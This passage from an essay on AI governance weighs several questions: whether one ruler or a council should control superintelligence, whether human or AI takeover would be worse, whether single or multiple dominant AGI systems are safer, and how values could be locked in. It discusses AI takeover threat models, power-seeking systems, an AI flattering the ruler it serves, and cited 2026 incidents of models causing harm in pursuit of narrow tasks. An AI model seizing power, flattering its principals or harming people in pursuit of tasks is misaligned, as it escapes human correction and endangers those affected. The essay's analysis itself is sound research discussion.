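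Such a council can also block useful decisions. If every member had a veto and each objected to a proposal 10 percent of the time, only 39 percent of proposals would pass. The council could give orders to an obedient system or amend the written statement for a value-trained one, so the designs can be combined. The rules for choosing the council would matter as much to a democracy as the technology.

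### The case for one person in charge

Some people who think about AI safety argue that one person in charge of an obedient superintelligence would be less dangerous than millions of people with one each. If everyone had AI that could invent new weapons or build stronger AI, somebody would eventually use it to destroy or dominate the rest. Preventing this might require watching everyone all the time, and whoever did the watching would have the concentrated power that giving everyone AI was supposed to avoid.

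They also think that rulers behave badly largely because the struggle for power makes them afraid, and that secure power might improve them. A dictator who could lose his life in a coup has reasons to spy on, jail and kill people. On this view, a ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing himself. If he wished other people even slightly more good than harm, they might live very well.

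Nobody has ever held power that secure, so nobody can test the theory directly, but the nearest cases are discouraging. King Leopold II had to deal with a parliament in Belgium, but he ruled the Congo Free State as his personal property and did far worse there, where almost nobody could stop him. His agents ran a system of forced labour, hostage-taking and mutilation that may have killed millions of people.

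Leopold needed people to collect rubber, whereas a ruler with robots would need nobody's labour. But people whom a ruler doesn't need are safe only for as long as he cares about them. In the nineteenth century, the United States had little need for Native Americans' labour and took their land anyway.

Even a well-meaning ruler could do great harm by imposing a religion or ideology on everyone. A wise AI adviser might talk him out of it, but rulers often prefer advisers who agree with them, and an obedient AI could flatter him more than any human adviser ever has. The ruler's beliefs would depend heavily on how the AI presented the world to him, so the developer's values might matter even in a system built purely to obey.

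The argument against giving everyone dangerous AI is stronger than the argument for trusting one person with it. If everyone had it, defenders would have to succeed against every kind of weapon, and a single failure could be fatal. Better defences may keep up with some threats, as when a neighbour's AI cures an engineered virus or a police drone shoots down an assassin's. But a council, or several branches of government, could also restrict dangerous AI, so the danger doesn't show that only one person should control it.

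### Human takeover and AI takeover

Tom Davidson's rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025) questions whether a takeover by humans would be better than one by AI, as people who race to keep AI under human control assume. He expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better, on average, than a randomly chosen person would. He argues that people fall far short of their own standards, while current models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. He adds that society rewards people for immoral behaviour more than training rewards AI for it, and that developers can choose what to put in the training data.

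Forethought acknowledges that this could change, because developers will increasingly train AI to complete long, profitable tasks, and a smaller share of its training will teach it to be helpful, honest and harmless. The incidents of 2026, in which models did harm in pursuit of narrow tasks, suggest that this risk is serious.

Comparing the average AI with the average person may also be misleading, because neither would necessarily be the one to take over. An AI that seized power would be one whose alignment had failed, and its values might be completely alien to people. Davidson notes that a person who seized power would be more likely than most to have the "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism).

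Davidson also points out that people know much less about what an AI's values would be than about a human's. This could reverse his conclusion. In a hypothetical example where values are scored from 0 to 100, people average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, while AI systems average 60 but with a standard deviation of 25.

| How bad the one that takes over is | AI's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
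| Average | 60 | 50 |
| Half a standard deviation below average | 47.5 | 45 |
| One standard deviation below | 35 | 40 |
| Two standard deviations below | 10 | 30 |

With these numbers, AI takeover is better than human takeover only if whoever takes over is not much worse than average. If a takeover happened because something had gone badly wrong, human takeover would be better.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the note recalled frequent discussions of this question at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how AI might cause great suffering. The commenter and others had concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. The commenter also said that readers were missing the "might" in the title. Hubinger's view is closer to Davidson's. He would probably pick Claude 3 Opus over a median human if each acted on the values it would hold after ideal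 reflection, though he thought the choice would be close.

Nobody knows enough to settle the comparison. But it is reasonable to ask advocates of winning which human would be in control, because Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* counts a group seizing power with AI as one way humanity could be disempowered. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly could also make an American dictator's rule last.

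### Whether good intentions are enough

Some people object to a project taking enough power to rule the world, even if it would use that power kindly, because everyone else would lose the ability to refuse. Persuading people by argument respects that ability, and so, mostly, does getting rich by selling them things they want.

In the philosopher Philip Pettit's related account of freedom, a slave with a kind master still isn't free, because the master could change his mind. Everyone outside a winning project would likewise live by its permission, and would have lost their means of correcting it. Ordinary people behave fairly well partly because others can criticise them, refuse to work with them or vote them out, and a winner with complete power would face none of that pressure.

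This objection is a problem for anyone who wants a democracy to win for the sake of democratic values. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's people. If their elected government used AGI to rule the world, 96 percent of the people it ruled would have no vote. This might be better than rule by a dictator, but most of the world would reasonably refuse to call it democratic.

An international coalition would be more legitimate, particularly if citizens had approved it and could oversee it. A fast intelligence explosion might leave no time to arrange this. Many people would accept an illegitimate winner if the only alternative were extinction or a much crueller ruler. But leaders have a strong incentive to believe that they are in this situation, and a race encourages the belief that a rival is about to win.

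### One dominant system or many

If several superintelligences coexisted, no single set of values would steer the future. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, philosophers who studied what they call the polarity problem, tentatively think this would be safer for humanity. They imagine that each AGI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about 10 percent of them will be on humanity's side, and people might use alliances among the systems to protect themselves, as small countries do.

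Developers also get more than one try if there are many AI systems. They learned to train today's language models partly by seeing earlier ones go wrong, and a single dominant system might not allow this trial and error. If defence is at least about as easy as attack, a badly behaved AI would be less dangerous among many well-behaved ones, much as criminals are in a society that mostly obeys the law.

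Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity could be destroyed as a bystander if the systems fought one another for long enough. Competition could also erode good values without any fighting. Rendall and colleagues warn that systems that don't put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do, and that even an aligned system might not stay aligned if it had to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

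The effect can be slow and still decisive. Suppose two groups of AI systems start out with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows 10 percent a year, while the other spends some of its income on people and grows 9 percent. After a century, the group that spends on people has 29 percent of the combined resources, and after five centuries it has 1 percent. A tax that made both groups support people equally would prevent this, if someone were strong enough to collect it.

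Whether one system or many survive depends, in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, on three lengths of time. The lag is how far the second AGI is behind the first. Attack time is how long the first needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disable the second, and defence time is how long the second needs to protect itself. The first system ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

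With a lag of 60 days, an attack time of six and a defence time of three, the second system is ready after 63 days, which is too late to survive. With a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of three, it is ready after 18 days and survives. How long the systems take to become powerful doesn't matter if it is the same for both, because it delays the attack and the defence equally.

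If Raschka's 93-day lag for open-weight models also applied to AGI, any attack that the leader could prepare in less than 93 days would succeed, however quickly the follower could prepare a defence. But the leading American laboratories can be only about a week apart. With a seven-day lag, the follower would have 23 days to prepare for an attack that took the leader 30 days to prepare.

Attack is often easier than defence in hacking, at least when neither side spends much. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has a 1 percent chance of fixing the one the attacker uses. If the defender finds and fixes 90 of the flaws, it stops that attack 90 percent of the time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect heavier investment to favour the defence, which would help multiple systems survive.

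Their model is about AI systems that seek power for themselves, but it also shows a risk of trying to win. A long lead makes a single dominant system more likely. A country that sought a lead of a year or two to make its values prevail would therefore raise the chance that everything depended on one system, with no other to correct it if its alignment failed. A very close race, however, favours contestants who take risks with safety.

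### How values could become permanent

Lock-in means that values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time because those in power can prevent change. Rulers have often tried to achieve this, but they failed because they died, their heirs disagreed, their officials and soldiers changed sides, or a rival became stronger.

AGI could remove these causes of failure. A government could store its goals in software, keep many backup copies and check them against one another for errors. AI could watch for rebellion and put it down without human soldiers. Better medicine might let a ruler live much longer, or an obedient system might keep following his instructions after his death. If no other country had comparable AI, none could defeat him.

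The time an order lasts depends heavily on how small its yearly risk of collapse becomes.

| Chance of collapse each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

An order with a 1 percent annual risk of collapse would have even odds of surviving for 69 years, which is how long the Soviet Union existed. It would have to be far more stable to last a thousand years.

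Several things could keep the risk higher. The developers might have to keep training new systems, and each generation could fail to inherit the previous one's values exactly, which is quite likely if alignment training keeps generalising as poorly as it does now. The members of a ruling council could fall out, or a single ruler could change his mind. Rivals with nuclear weapons could survive and catch up.

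People who hold wealth and power can still lose their position. In an interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud pointed out that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings who had once held absolute power became figureheads. The controller of a superintelligence might likewise keep signing the orders long after AI systems had begun to make the decisions.

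A democracy that won the race would have reason not to lock in its values. If the United States had permanently locked in its values in 1826, it would have kept slavery and women would never have got the vote. Later generations thought those values wrong and were able to change them. A winner that wanted democratic values to last would therefore have to preserve people's power to change the system's values, including those the winner most favoured, with no guarantee that they would choose well.
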